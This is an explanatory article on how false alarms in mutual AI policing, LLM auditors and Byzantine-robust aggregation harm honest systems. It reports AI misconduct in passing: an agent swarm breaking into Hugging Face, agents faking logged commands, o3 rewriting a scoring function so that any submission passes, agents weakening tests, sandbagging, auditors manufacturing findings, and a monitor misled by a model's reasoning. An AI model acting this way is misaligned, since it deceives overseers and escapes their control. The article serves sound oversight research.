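# How false alarms in mutual AI policing degrade cooperation among honest systems

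## What are mutual policing and a false alarm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work with one another, for example by training a shared model, splitting a programming job, or trading services on behalf of different owners. In mutual policing, the members of such a group monitor and judge one another's conduct, and can sanction a member that seems to have broken the group's rules. The sanction may be light, such as an extra check or less weight in a joint decision, or it may be as severe as temporary or permanent exclusion from the group's work.

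A false alarm, or false positive, is a judgement that an honest system has misbehaved. Here, "honest" means that the system follows the agreed rules, whatever its motives and even if its data or output look unusual. For example, a hospital computer might send odd statistics to a joint research project because the hospital treats a rare disease. That computer is honest, and if the other computers cut it off, they punish a cooperator even though the policing was meant to protect cooperation.

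### One case from start to finish

A case has five steps. A monitor observes some conduct, scores it, compares the score with a threshold (the amount of evidence it needs to act) and tells others. A sanction then follows.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) defines these steps exactly. It simulates a social media platform on which AI agents market products and compete for users' votes. The platform's rules forbid deceptive product claims. The agents are language-model agents, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes as large language models combined with software, such as tools, communication protocols and memory, to carry out tasks autonomously.

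Suppose agent B truthfully advertises a water filter that lasts three years. Agent A thinks the claim is false and reports B to the platform. Under a mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt call RepVote, the platform adds A's reliability to B's suspicion score. Reliability is (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), where v is the number of A's earlier reports that proved valid and f is the number that proved invalid. A newcomer's report therefore adds 2/3, which is exactly the threshold, so one report is enough to trigger a check. If A's only earlier report proved invalid, its new report adds just 1/2, and the platform doesn't check B until another agent reports it too.

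Once the score reaches the threshold, a small language model (the verifier) compares B's recent actions with the rules. It also reads A's stated justification, so A's mistake can carry over into the verifier's check. The verifier outputs 0, 0.5 or 1. If it outputs 1, the platform removes B, which then earns nothing for the rest of the run. A only has to report B to the platform, which acts for everyone. Without a platform, A would have to warn B's other partners itself, and each of them would have to decide how much to believe.

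The simplest mechanism in the same simulations omits most of this: the platform removes any agent that any other agent reports.

### Three settings

This kind of policing looks different when the members are machines training one model together. In distributed learning, each machine uses its own share of the data to compute a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each of the model's parameters to reduce its errors. A server combines the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round. In a variant called federated learning, the data stay with their owners, such as hospitals or banks, which share only gradients or updated parameters. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues date federated learning to 2016 in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023).

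Some participants may be Byzantine contributors, meaning that they may send anything, through a fault or by design. The conduct to observe is the gradient each machine sends. It is typically scored by its distance from the other gradients, and the sanction is to drop it for that round, give it less weight, or exclude the machine. Many systems use a robust aggregator, a rule for combining contributions that limits the influence of outliers, without identifying which machine is at fault. A server that does all the judging is an ordinary central monitor. The policing becomes mutual when the machines exchange gradients directly and each one screens what its neighbours send.

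A team of language-model agents usually has one owner and a common task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one such team of 45 agents, which searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, talked on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent then ruled on whether each submission was new and valid. Here the score is another agent's written opinion, and the threshold is implicit in the arbiter's judgement. The sanction is mild, since it rejects only a single finding. It would become exclusion if the agents tracked which agents' findings had failed and stopped reading those agents' posts. The owner controls every agent's configuration, so it can at least inspect the records and reinstate a wrongly excluded agent.

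Nobody has that power in an open network, where the agents belong to different owners. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, distinguishes closed cooperative teams from open "mixed-motive" systems, whose members may have competing objectives. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an agent in an open market may hire another agent for a specialised task, buy data or computing power, or manage funds for someone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how policing could work there. An agent that observes a breach reports it. Once someone has verified the breach, each of the offender's trading partners reduces the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it after the offender has made amends. The proposal is modelled on a hunting band in which even the lowest-status members could sanction an accomplished hunter.

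In *AgentCity* (2026), the results of monitoring, verification and adjudication contribute to an agent's reputation score, and agents whose scores fall below a threshold are excluded. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes soft exclusion, which leaves an agent running but with fewer partners and closer scrutiny, from hard exclusion, which removes it for a fixed period or number of interactions.

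In an open network, exclusion may harm a wrongly accused agent more than a guilty one. *Tempting the Agent* points out that whoever controls an agent can exploit its good reputation for one large gain and then return under a new identity. An agent that plans to cheat can therefore prepare for exclusion, but an honest agent has no reason to, and it loses a reputation it meant to keep.

### Why people propose it

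The argument for mutual policing is mostly that AI agents produce more activity than people can review. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluation group METR investigated. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR had to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. METR used AI for much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, though it is uncertain how reliable AI auditors are. Davenport (2026) writes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents.

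If people cannot monitor the agents, one alternative is to assign a trusted AI monitor to each agent. Ye and Steinhardt consider this hard to scale in decentralised systems, so they delegate supervision to the agents' peers, who are already present. Anthropic argues more broadly that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, that interactions between agents may come to outnumber all others, and that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, likewise want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the alignment of each model, although they do not single out peer policing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) lists tools for agent markets, including cryptographic identities that can be traced to a legal owner and access based on reputation.

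Agents that can see one another do not necessarily police one another. Anderson (2026) wrote in August, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that there was no evidence so far of any agent trying to report or stop the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Anderson also suspects that only agents already looking for a way to cheat would have found the message board, which would make them an unrepresentative sample of potential whistleblowers. Someone therefore has to design the policing, and that design affects how often it makes mistakes.

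Some who accept the problem prefer other solutions. Davenport would outlaw large swarms. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, keep the group but divide control so that every harmful outcome is one that at least k agents could each have prevented. In their example, six factories each discharge waste into one of two neighbouring lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. If three agents control two factories each, in the right order, then whenever fish die, two of the agents each had a way at some point to save them, whatever the others did. Mohsen and Naumov call this peer oversight, and it protects against a single rogue agent. It avoids false alarms because agents prevent harm through their own choices and don't have to accuse anybody, but it works only where the task allows control to be divided in this way.

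### Counting the errors

A check has two possible results, and the system being checked is either honest or misbehaving, so there are four cases. Let the base rate, π, be the share of systems that are misbehaving before anyone checks.

| | Honest system (share 1 − π) | Misbehaving system (share π) |
|---|---|---|
| **Check flags it** | False alarm: probability α | Detection: probability p |
| **Check passes it** | Correct pass: probability 1 − α | Missed detection: probability 1 − p |

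The false-alarm rate α is the probability that one check flags an honest system, and the detection rate p is the probability that one check flags a misbehaving one. If α is 0.02, a check flags two in every hundred honest systems on average. The share of flags that are wrong is a different quantity, which also depends on p and π. Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more offenders but also flags more honest systems, so p and α tend to rise together.

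Published false-alarm rates do not always refer to a single check. Ye and Steinhardt report the share of rule-abiding agents that a mechanism has removed by a given round, out of fifteen, so their figure accumulates over the rounds. With an α of 0.01 and fifteen independent checks, an honest agent has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once. They also use a more capable language model to decide which agents were rule-abiding, so their error counts depend on that model's judgement.

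Two other events resemble a false alarm. One is the malicious accusation. If A knows that B's claim about the water filter is true but reports B anyway to get rid of a competitor, A is lying. A false alarm occurs only if the verifier, or some other monitor, believes the lie. B suffers the same harm whether the accusation is a lie or a mistake, but the remedies differ, because penalties for false reports may deter a liar but don't make a sincere monitor more accurate. They can even increase the number of honest agents who are harmed. Backfire, one of Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms, removes any agent whose report the verifier rejects, whether the agent made an honest mistake or ran a campaign of false reports.

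The other is the correct report of an honest mistake. Suppose a fault in B's software makes B advertise a filter life of thirty years. B meant no harm, but the claim is false and the rule forbids it, so the flag is right. How severe the response should be is still an open question. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain, puts broken agents in a separate, time-limited quarantine. If nobody repairs an agent in time, it faces the ordinary escalating sanctions.

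### How a false alarm reduces cooperation

Researchers study the consequences with two simple games. The players may be people, language-model agents, or reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation, because a player can respond to a defection by defecting in later rounds. Compared with continued cooperation, the first defector gains 2 points once, then loses 2 in every round when both defect.

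The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and any tokens they put into a common pot are multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24. If all four contribute nothing for this reason, each is left with the original 20. In many versions, the players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings, which is a sanction in the sense used above.

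A false alarm can do damage in three ways, both in these games and in the systems they model. Most directly, the group loses the accused member's contribution. When the others drop the hospital's gradient, the model learns less about the rare disease, and the remaining participants may not have the data to make up for it.

The accused may also change its behaviour. Suppose a player cooperates, but its partner wrongly records a defection and retaliates. The player sees an unprovoked defection, and if it retaliates too, both drop from 3 points a round to 1. Something similar can happen to a program that learns from reward. A penalty after honest conduct makes that conduct less likely, and the learning rule treats mistaken and deserved penalties alike. The effect on language-model agents is less clear, and *Law at the Speed of AI* treats it as unknown whether signals of disapproval from other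 agents change an agent's later conduct at all.

A false alarm can also make bystanders trust less. They may believe the accusation and avoid the accused, and under *AgentCity*'s scheme an agent loses reputation faster as its score nears the exclusion threshold. Or they may learn that the accusation was wrong, conclude that honest conduct won't protect them, and hold back their own contributions. In joint training, the damage is mostly the lost contribution, because a machine whose gradient the server drops in one round will normally send an equally honest one in the next. On an open market, where agents choose their partners and hear about one another's records, a single false alarm can do all three kinds of damage.

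## How many flagged systems are honest?

The harm a group suffers from false alarms depends on how many of the systems it flags are honest. Suppose 1,000 systems trade on a network and ten of them (1%) are misbehaving. A monitor checks each system once, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the ten offenders (10 × 0.95) and 49.5 of the 990 honest systems (990 × 0.05). About 84% of the 59 flagged systems are therefore honest, even though the monitor judges 95% of all systems correctly.

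Bayes' rule gives the general result:

share of flagged systems that are guilty = πp / (πp + (1 − π)α)

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of guilt after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio p/α. The ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which makes a flag fairly strong evidence. But the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag raises them only to 19 to 99. With p at 95%, the table shows how the share of flagged systems that are guilty changes with the base rate and the false-alarm rate.

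| Base rate (π) | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | almost 100% |

Few people have measured the base rate for AI agents in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, used a language model to judge about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Among other behaviours, it looked for monitor evasion, meaning that an agent weakened tests or reviews without the user's permission. The judge found monitor evasion in 14.7% of sessions in a public collection and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, it found 0.7% and no severe cases. The base rate therefore depends heavily on which rule the monitors enforce and whom they watch. If the monitor in the example above looked for any monitor evasion in the public sessions,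 about 77% of its flags would be correct. This would fall to 27% if it looked only for severe cases in those sessions, and to 12% if it looked for any evasion in Transluce's own sessions.

The base rate of misbehaviour may also be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If misbehaviour fell from 2% to 0.2% and the monitor stayed the same, the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 28% to under 4%.

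### Repeated checks and many monitors

A system that stays on a network for long will face many checks. With α at 5%, an honest system has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing 20 independent checks, so 64% of honest systems collect at least one flag. Among the 1,000 systems, about 635 honest ones and all ten offenders would be flagged. If a single flag were enough for exclusion, fewer than 2% of the excluded systems would be guilty. To keep an honest system's risk of being flagged below 5% over 20 checks, the monitor would need an α of about 0.26%. Over 1,000 checks, which an agent might face if someone screened each of its trades, α would have to be about 0.005%.

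This calculation assumes that each check errs independently. But a monitor that misreads some lasting feature of an honest system will probably misread it again. Fewer honest systems then get flagged at all, but those that do get flagged repeatedly and look like habitual offenders.

Adding monitors can help or hurt, depending on how the group combines their verdicts. Suppose ten independent monitors, each with a false-alarm rate (α) of 1%, check the same honest system. If a single guilty verdict is enough to convict, the probability of a false conviction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If at least six must agree, the probability is about two in ten billion.

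The simplest mechanism in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations uses the "any one may convict" rule. Under this rule, an honest member's risk of being flagged rises as the group grows, because in mutual policing every new member is also a new monitor. In a group of 100, each honest member has 99 monitors, and at an α of 1% the chance that at least one of them flags it is 63%.

However, the majority rule misses many offenders when offences are hard to see. A majority of ten monitors almost never misses an offender if each monitor detects 95% of them, but it catches only 17% of offenders if each monitor detects 40%.

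### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Two in ten billion is far too low, because the calculation again assumes that the monitors err independently. Agent B's claim about the water filter is true, but if all ten monitors learned from similar text that such claims are typical of scams, all ten will flag B.

Suppose one honest system in 200 makes a true claim of this kind that fools every monitor, and each monitor makes other, independent errors on about another 0.5% of honest systems. Each monitor's α is still about 1%. But a majority vote now convicts 0.5% of honest systems, half the rate of a single monitor, so voting protects them much less than it would if all errors were independent. Under the "any one may convict" rule, shared errors reduce false convictions from 9.6% to about 5%, because the same number of mistaken flags falls on fewer systems.

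Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that had the same developer or base architecture, and also between models that were individually more accurate. So replacing weak monitors with strong ones should reduce errors, but the monitors may share a larger fraction of those that remain.

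*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

Researchers can express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language-model judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, and estimated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for averaging n equally correlated judgements, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives the same figure when r is 0.21. Enlarging the panel would add little, since by this formula a hundred such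 judges would be equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of them would be equivalent to five.

Mixing developers doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well nine judges from seven model families could identify how sentences relate in meaning, using a dataset with 100 human annotations per item. The panel was worth about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. That held across tasks, prompts and temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

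These experiments measured errors on exam questions and in judgements of text, not false accusations. The average correlation across all errors may not match the correlation among false alarms, which are errors about honest systems only. The pattern of correlation also matters, because Hossain and colleagues found that which voting method works better depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group. They recommend first estimating shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. For mutual policing, that would mean running every monitor on systems known to be honest and counting how often several monitors flag the same system.

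Monitors can also make the same error because they read the same evidence. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes a case from an Anthropic incident report of September 2026, in which an AI monitor reviewed the actions of the company's model Claude. Claude's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that Claude was working in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it saw that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. The reasoning caused missed detections in this case, but misleading text can also cause false alarms, for instance when every monitor reads the same mistaken accusation. Using monitors with different training would not help much if they all relied on that text.

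### AI auditors reading transcripts

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides the most useful data for estimating α when one AI judges another. It contains 10,919 transcripts, or step-by-step records, of AI agents working on software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, confirming 1,014 as benign and finding some behaviour of interest in the other 1,676. METR presumes that the remaining transcripts are benign, but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong.

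The two behaviours that matter most in the dataset are reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by cheating on the task, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability. METR found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. Most of the sandbagging examples are artificial. METR made them by instructing a model to underperform, then having another model edit the instruction out of the first model's reasoning.

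METR then asked language models to score the hand-reviewed transcripts from 0 to 10. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the benign transcripts, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that was roughly how many false alarms its staff could handle during an evaluation. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) also set a monitor's threshold to flag 5% of the runs in which the agent had done only its assigned task. In such studies, researchers choose the false alarm rate and then measure how much misbehavior the monitor catches at that rate.

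In October 2026 Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with two of its original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused the task. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor recognised one blatant case, in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten a shared scoring function so that any submission would pass.

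*AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' news report on the study, says GPT-5 detected 98% of reward hacking and that detection of sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. METR's lower figure for reward hacking may partly reflect noise, since METR had few examples. According to OpenTools, the auditors would produce 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches at scale, so 60% of flagged transcripts would be innocent. By Bayes' rule, a monitor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. If only 1% did, about 83% of its flags would be false.

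A higher threshold would lower α, but the auditors' scores make a large reduction hard. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, which leaves few useful places to put a threshold. People can accept only a very small number of false positives in mutual policing with automatic exclusion, and METR concluded that its monitors need significant improvement for uses with that requirement.

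Real false-alarm rates could well be higher than 5% at the same threshold. METR's main results compare misbehaviour with entirely benign runs and leave out transcripts with unrelated labels, such as an agent solving a problem by brute force. Monitors on a network would have to judge such odd but permitted conduct all the time.

Other measurements from 2026 give lower rates under special conditions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. That is encouraging about detection, but two benign models provide very little evidence about α, because a method that flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

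Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can create false alarms. They trained an AI auditor to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or simply for identifying the planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got a better auditor by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by using models with nothing planted in them for half of the training. Its score for avoiding false positives stayed at 99.6%, but they could not keep false positives low without the benign models. A network that rewards monitors for every offence they report, and never tests them on honest systems, would make the same mistake.

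All these tests rely on cases where someone knows the right answer, which investigators of a real incident usually don't. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The inquiry relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than the investigators could check. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents probably made errors nobody caught, and think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they did find.

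Their second warning is that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable about deception. The summaries may also have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which could make a bystander look like a conspirator. Finally, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating copies of itself. Agents had also faked some of their own logged commands in about 7% of the transcripts, so the records weren't fully reliable.

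A later benchmark supports the first warning. *How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) gave twelve models the logs of another swarm of OpenAI agents and compared their reports with one by human investigators. The best model averaged 51.5% on a score that combined coverage of 38 findings with the quality of the summary. The score reflects how much the models missed but not how often they accused an innocent agent, which remains largely unmeasured in investigations of this kind.

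### Estimating how common misbehaviour is, and convicting one system

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every offender. Estimation works because someone who knows the error rates can subtract the expected false alarms from the total number of flags. If q is the share of systems that a monitor flags, the base rate is approximately (q − α)/(p − α). In the example of 1,000 systems, the monitor flags 5.9%, and (0.059 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) gives the correct base rate of 1%, even though 84% of the flags were wrong.

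The estimate needs a large sample and an accurate value of α. With 1,000 systems, chance typically shifts it by about 0.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the base rate. With 100,000, the typical shift is below 0.1 points. A larger sample doesn't correct an error in α, however. If the monitor's true false-alarm rate were 4% and the analyst assumed 5%, the analyst would estimate a base rate of 1% from the same 5.9% flag rate, when the real one was about 2%.

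This subtraction doesn't work for a single accused system. Knowing that about 50 of 59 flags are false doesn't reveal which 50, and if a group excludes all 59 systems, most of those it loses will be honest. The group needs more evidence about each system before it acts, such as flags from other monitors that don't share the first one's errors.

Transluce took some of this care even though it was only estimating a rate. Whenever the judge model rated an incident severe, a second model from a different developer argued for innocence and then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers used the disagreements to revise the judge's instructions. Some cases still stayed doubtful, such as a session in which an agent repeatedly overrode a project's protections against unreviewed changes and the user just asked it to commit more. A few cases like that are tolerable in a survey, but a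 monitor can't punish the agent fairly without knowing whether the user had agreed to the shortcut, and the transcript doesn't make that clear.

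## What does filtering cost when nobody cheats?

In distributed learning, the server often puts each round's gradients through a robust aggregator, which limits the influence of outliers, instead of deciding whether any particular machine is Byzantine. This is milder than exclusion, but when none of the machines is Byzantine, every value the aggregator suppresses comes from an honest one. The harm is also easier to calculate here than in other kinds of policing, because it is mostly lost information.

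### How the rules combine contributions

Suppose five machines each send a value for the same parameter: 1, 2, 3, 5 and 19. The simplest rule takes the mean, which is 6. If all five machines are honest, 6 is the right answer, because the aim is to reduce the average error over everybody's data. But if a fault made the last machine send a million instead of 19, the mean would jump to about 200,000. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) starts from the fact that a single Byzantine machine can skew a plain average by any amount.

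To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of values. In the example, the median is 3, and it would still be 3 if the 19 were a million.

The trimmed mean is a compromise. For each parameter, the server deletes the f̂ largest and f̂ smallest values, then averages the remaining n − 2f̂. Here f̂ is the number of Byzantine contributors the operator wants to withstand. If the values are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 19 and f̂ = 1, the server deletes 1 and 19 and averages the rest, which gives 3.33. The 1 is close to the other values, but the server deletes it because it is the smallest.

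A trimmed mean discards 2f̂ values per parameter in every round, whether or not any machine is cheating. With 20 honest machines and f̂ = 5, it discards half the honest values. If each discarded value counts as a flag, the false-alarm rate is 50%. The machines can't lower this rate by behaving better, because the operator fixed f̂ before seeing any evidence.

The other two rules treat each machine's whole gradient as one point, in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. A distant gradient pulls on it no harder than a near one, so an attacker gains little by sending an enormous gradient. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary median.

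Krum uses the contribution with the lowest score as the update and ignores the rest. To score a contribution, the server averages the squared distances from it to the n − f̂ nearest contributions, including itself (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026, *Byzantine Machine Learning*). In the example with f̂ = 1, the server picks 3, whose four nearest values are 3, 2, 1 and 5. The squared distances are 0, 1, 4 and 4, so its score is 2.25. The next lowest score is 2.75, for the contribution 2. A popular extension, Multi-Krum, averages the m contributions with the lowest scores.

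All four robust rules give about 3 here, which is half the right answer if everyone is honest. They can differ more when there are several parameters. Suppose each of three honest machines has data about a different parameter, and they send the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean moves every parameter by a third. The coordinate-wise median moves none of them, because two of the three machines sent 0 for each parameter, so all three useful contributions are lost. The geometric median equals the mean in this case, while Krum has a three-way tie and keeps one machine's gradient arbitrarily.

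### Measuring the error

To compare such rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a criterion called (f, κ)-robustness. The server doesn't know which contributors are honest, so the criterion considers every possible group S of n − f contributors out of n. Let x̄ be the average of the group's contributions, and let the variance be their average squared distance from x̄. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any contributions at all and any such group,

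‖output − x̄‖² ≤ κ × variance of the group

κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. If κ is 0.25, the output differs from the honest average by at most half the standard deviation of the honest contributions. Scaling the error by the variance is reasonable because a server can hardly tell an attacker from an honest outlier when the honest contributions are far apart.

Under the definition, if n − f contributions are identical, their variance is zero, so the rule must also output exactly their common value, whatever the other f contributors send. Most of the results below follow from this requirement.

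Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), even when the operator knows f exactly. With 20 contributors, two of them Byzantine, this minimum is 0.125. Common rules do worse. For the same case, Bareilles and colleagues prove that the best possible κ is between 1 and about 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and about 2.6 for Multi-Krum averaging 18 contributions. These ranges are wide, although they improve on earlier bounds that researchers had thought tight.

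### The bound when every contributor is honest

Until recently, theorists mostly studied how well robust aggregators work under attack. In *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang, Shi and Li (2025) studied the case with no Byzantine contributors and found almost no earlier theory on it. They proved that even when everyone is honest, any aggregator that can withstand f̂ Byzantine contributors has a κ of at least f̂/(n − f̂), so its worst-case error still grows with f̂.

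A small example meets this bound exactly. Eight honest contributors send 1 and two honest contributors send 6. The mean is 2, and the variance is (8 × 1² + 2 × 4²)/10 = 4. To withstand two Byzantine contributors, the operator uses a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2. The server deletes both 6s and two of the 1s, then averages the remaining six 1s to get 1. The squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1, which equals the variance, 4, times 2/8.

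Any rule that gives the same protection would make this error. Eight of the ten contributions are identical, and a rule that withstands two Byzantine contributors has to output the value those eight share. The server receives the same ten numbers whether the 6s come from attackers or from honest contributors with unusual data, so a rule that always ignores the 6s when they come from attackers must also ignore them when they are honest.

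The general bound comes from the same arrangement, with n − f̂ contributors agreeing on one value and f̂ on another. The table gives the results for 20 honest contributors.

| f̂ | Honest values a trimmed mean deletes | Lower bound on κ | Worst-case error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 |

When nobody cheats, the trimmed mean's coefficient is exactly f̂/(n − f̂), so in the worst case no equally protective rule does better. The two medians have higher coefficients because they have no f̂ that the operator can lower. With 20 contributors, the coordinate-wise median always discards all but the middle two values, so its coefficient is 0.82 even if the operator expects only two faults. Yang and colleagues put the geometric median's coefficient at 1.

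### Setting f̂ too high or too low

In practice an operator doesn't know f, and may choose an f̂ that is too high or too low. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the consequences of both mistakes. If f̂ is at least as large as f, the lower bound on κ becomes

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

This bound reduces to Yang and colleagues' bound when f = 0 and to Allouah and colleagues' older minimum when f = f̂. The bound rises with f̂, so each unit of unneeded protection makes the worst case worse.

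It also rises with f, because a Byzantine contributor can make the filter suppress an honest minority without sending anything odd. Suppose one of the eight contributors who send 1 in the example is Byzantine. By sending 1 like its neighbours, it completes the group of eight that the rule must follow. The nine honest contributors now have an average of 2.11 and a variance of 4.32, but the output is still 1. The squared error is 1.23, or 2/7 of the variance, as the formula predicts.

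Chen and colleagues also found that replacing each contribution with the average of its n − f̂ nearest neighbours, then applying Krum, gives a κ at most 84 times the lower bound. The upper and lower bounds therefore grow with f̂ in the same way, but a factor of 84 leaves the size of the error very uncertain. With 20 honest contributors and f̂ = 2, the lower bound on κ is 0.11 and the upper bound is about 9.3.

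If f̂ is smaller than f, there may be no limit on the error. Suppose seven honest contributors send 1, three Byzantine ones send a million, and the operator has set f̂ to 2. The trimmed mean deletes two of the millions and two of the 1s. One of the six remaining values is a million, so the output is about 167,000. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by sending larger numbers.

Setting f̂ too high is therefore a much smaller mistake than setting it too low. When everyone is honest, too large an f̂ adds less than one standard deviation of error to a trimmed mean, because f̂ must be below n/2, whereas too small an f̂ can lead to an error of any size. Chen and colleagues advise operators never to set f̂ below f, and otherwise to keep the excess as small as possible. This advice is hard to follow without knowing f, and it tends to favour a large f̂ and more false alarms.

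The danger of a small f̂ depends on what attackers can do. The error can be unlimited only if a contributor can send arbitrary numbers. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attack, in which some machines' training examples have wrong labels. Under this attack, the plain mean can do better than the robust rules when the machines' data differ, because the robust rules are too conservative. An operator who can rule out arbitrary messages, for example by checking that every machine runs the right software, may be better off without the filter.

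### Why longer training doesn't remove the error

When the honest contributors have different data, the filter can push the model in the same wrong direction every round. This does more harm than an error in one round that later rounds correct.

Suppose the ten contributors are training a model with a single parameter, w. Eight have data that fit w = 1 best, and two have data that fit w = 6 best. Each contributor's error is half the squared distance between w and its best-fit value, so its gradient is w minus that value. The average error is lowest at w = 2, where it is 2. But a trimmed mean with f̂ = 2 discards both w − 6 gradients and always outputs w − 1, so training with any sensible step size settles at w = 1, where the average error is 2.5. The true average gradient there is −1, but the filtered gradient is zero, so further training doesn't reduce the error.

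The theory gives the same result in general form. Let G² be an upper limit on heterogeneity, meaning the variance of the honest contributors' gradients at any setting of the model. In the example the variance is 4 everywhere, so G² = 4. Allouah and colleagues prove that with a suitable step size, after T rounds of full gradient descent, the squared size of the honest contributors' average gradient is at most

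4κG² + (a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T)

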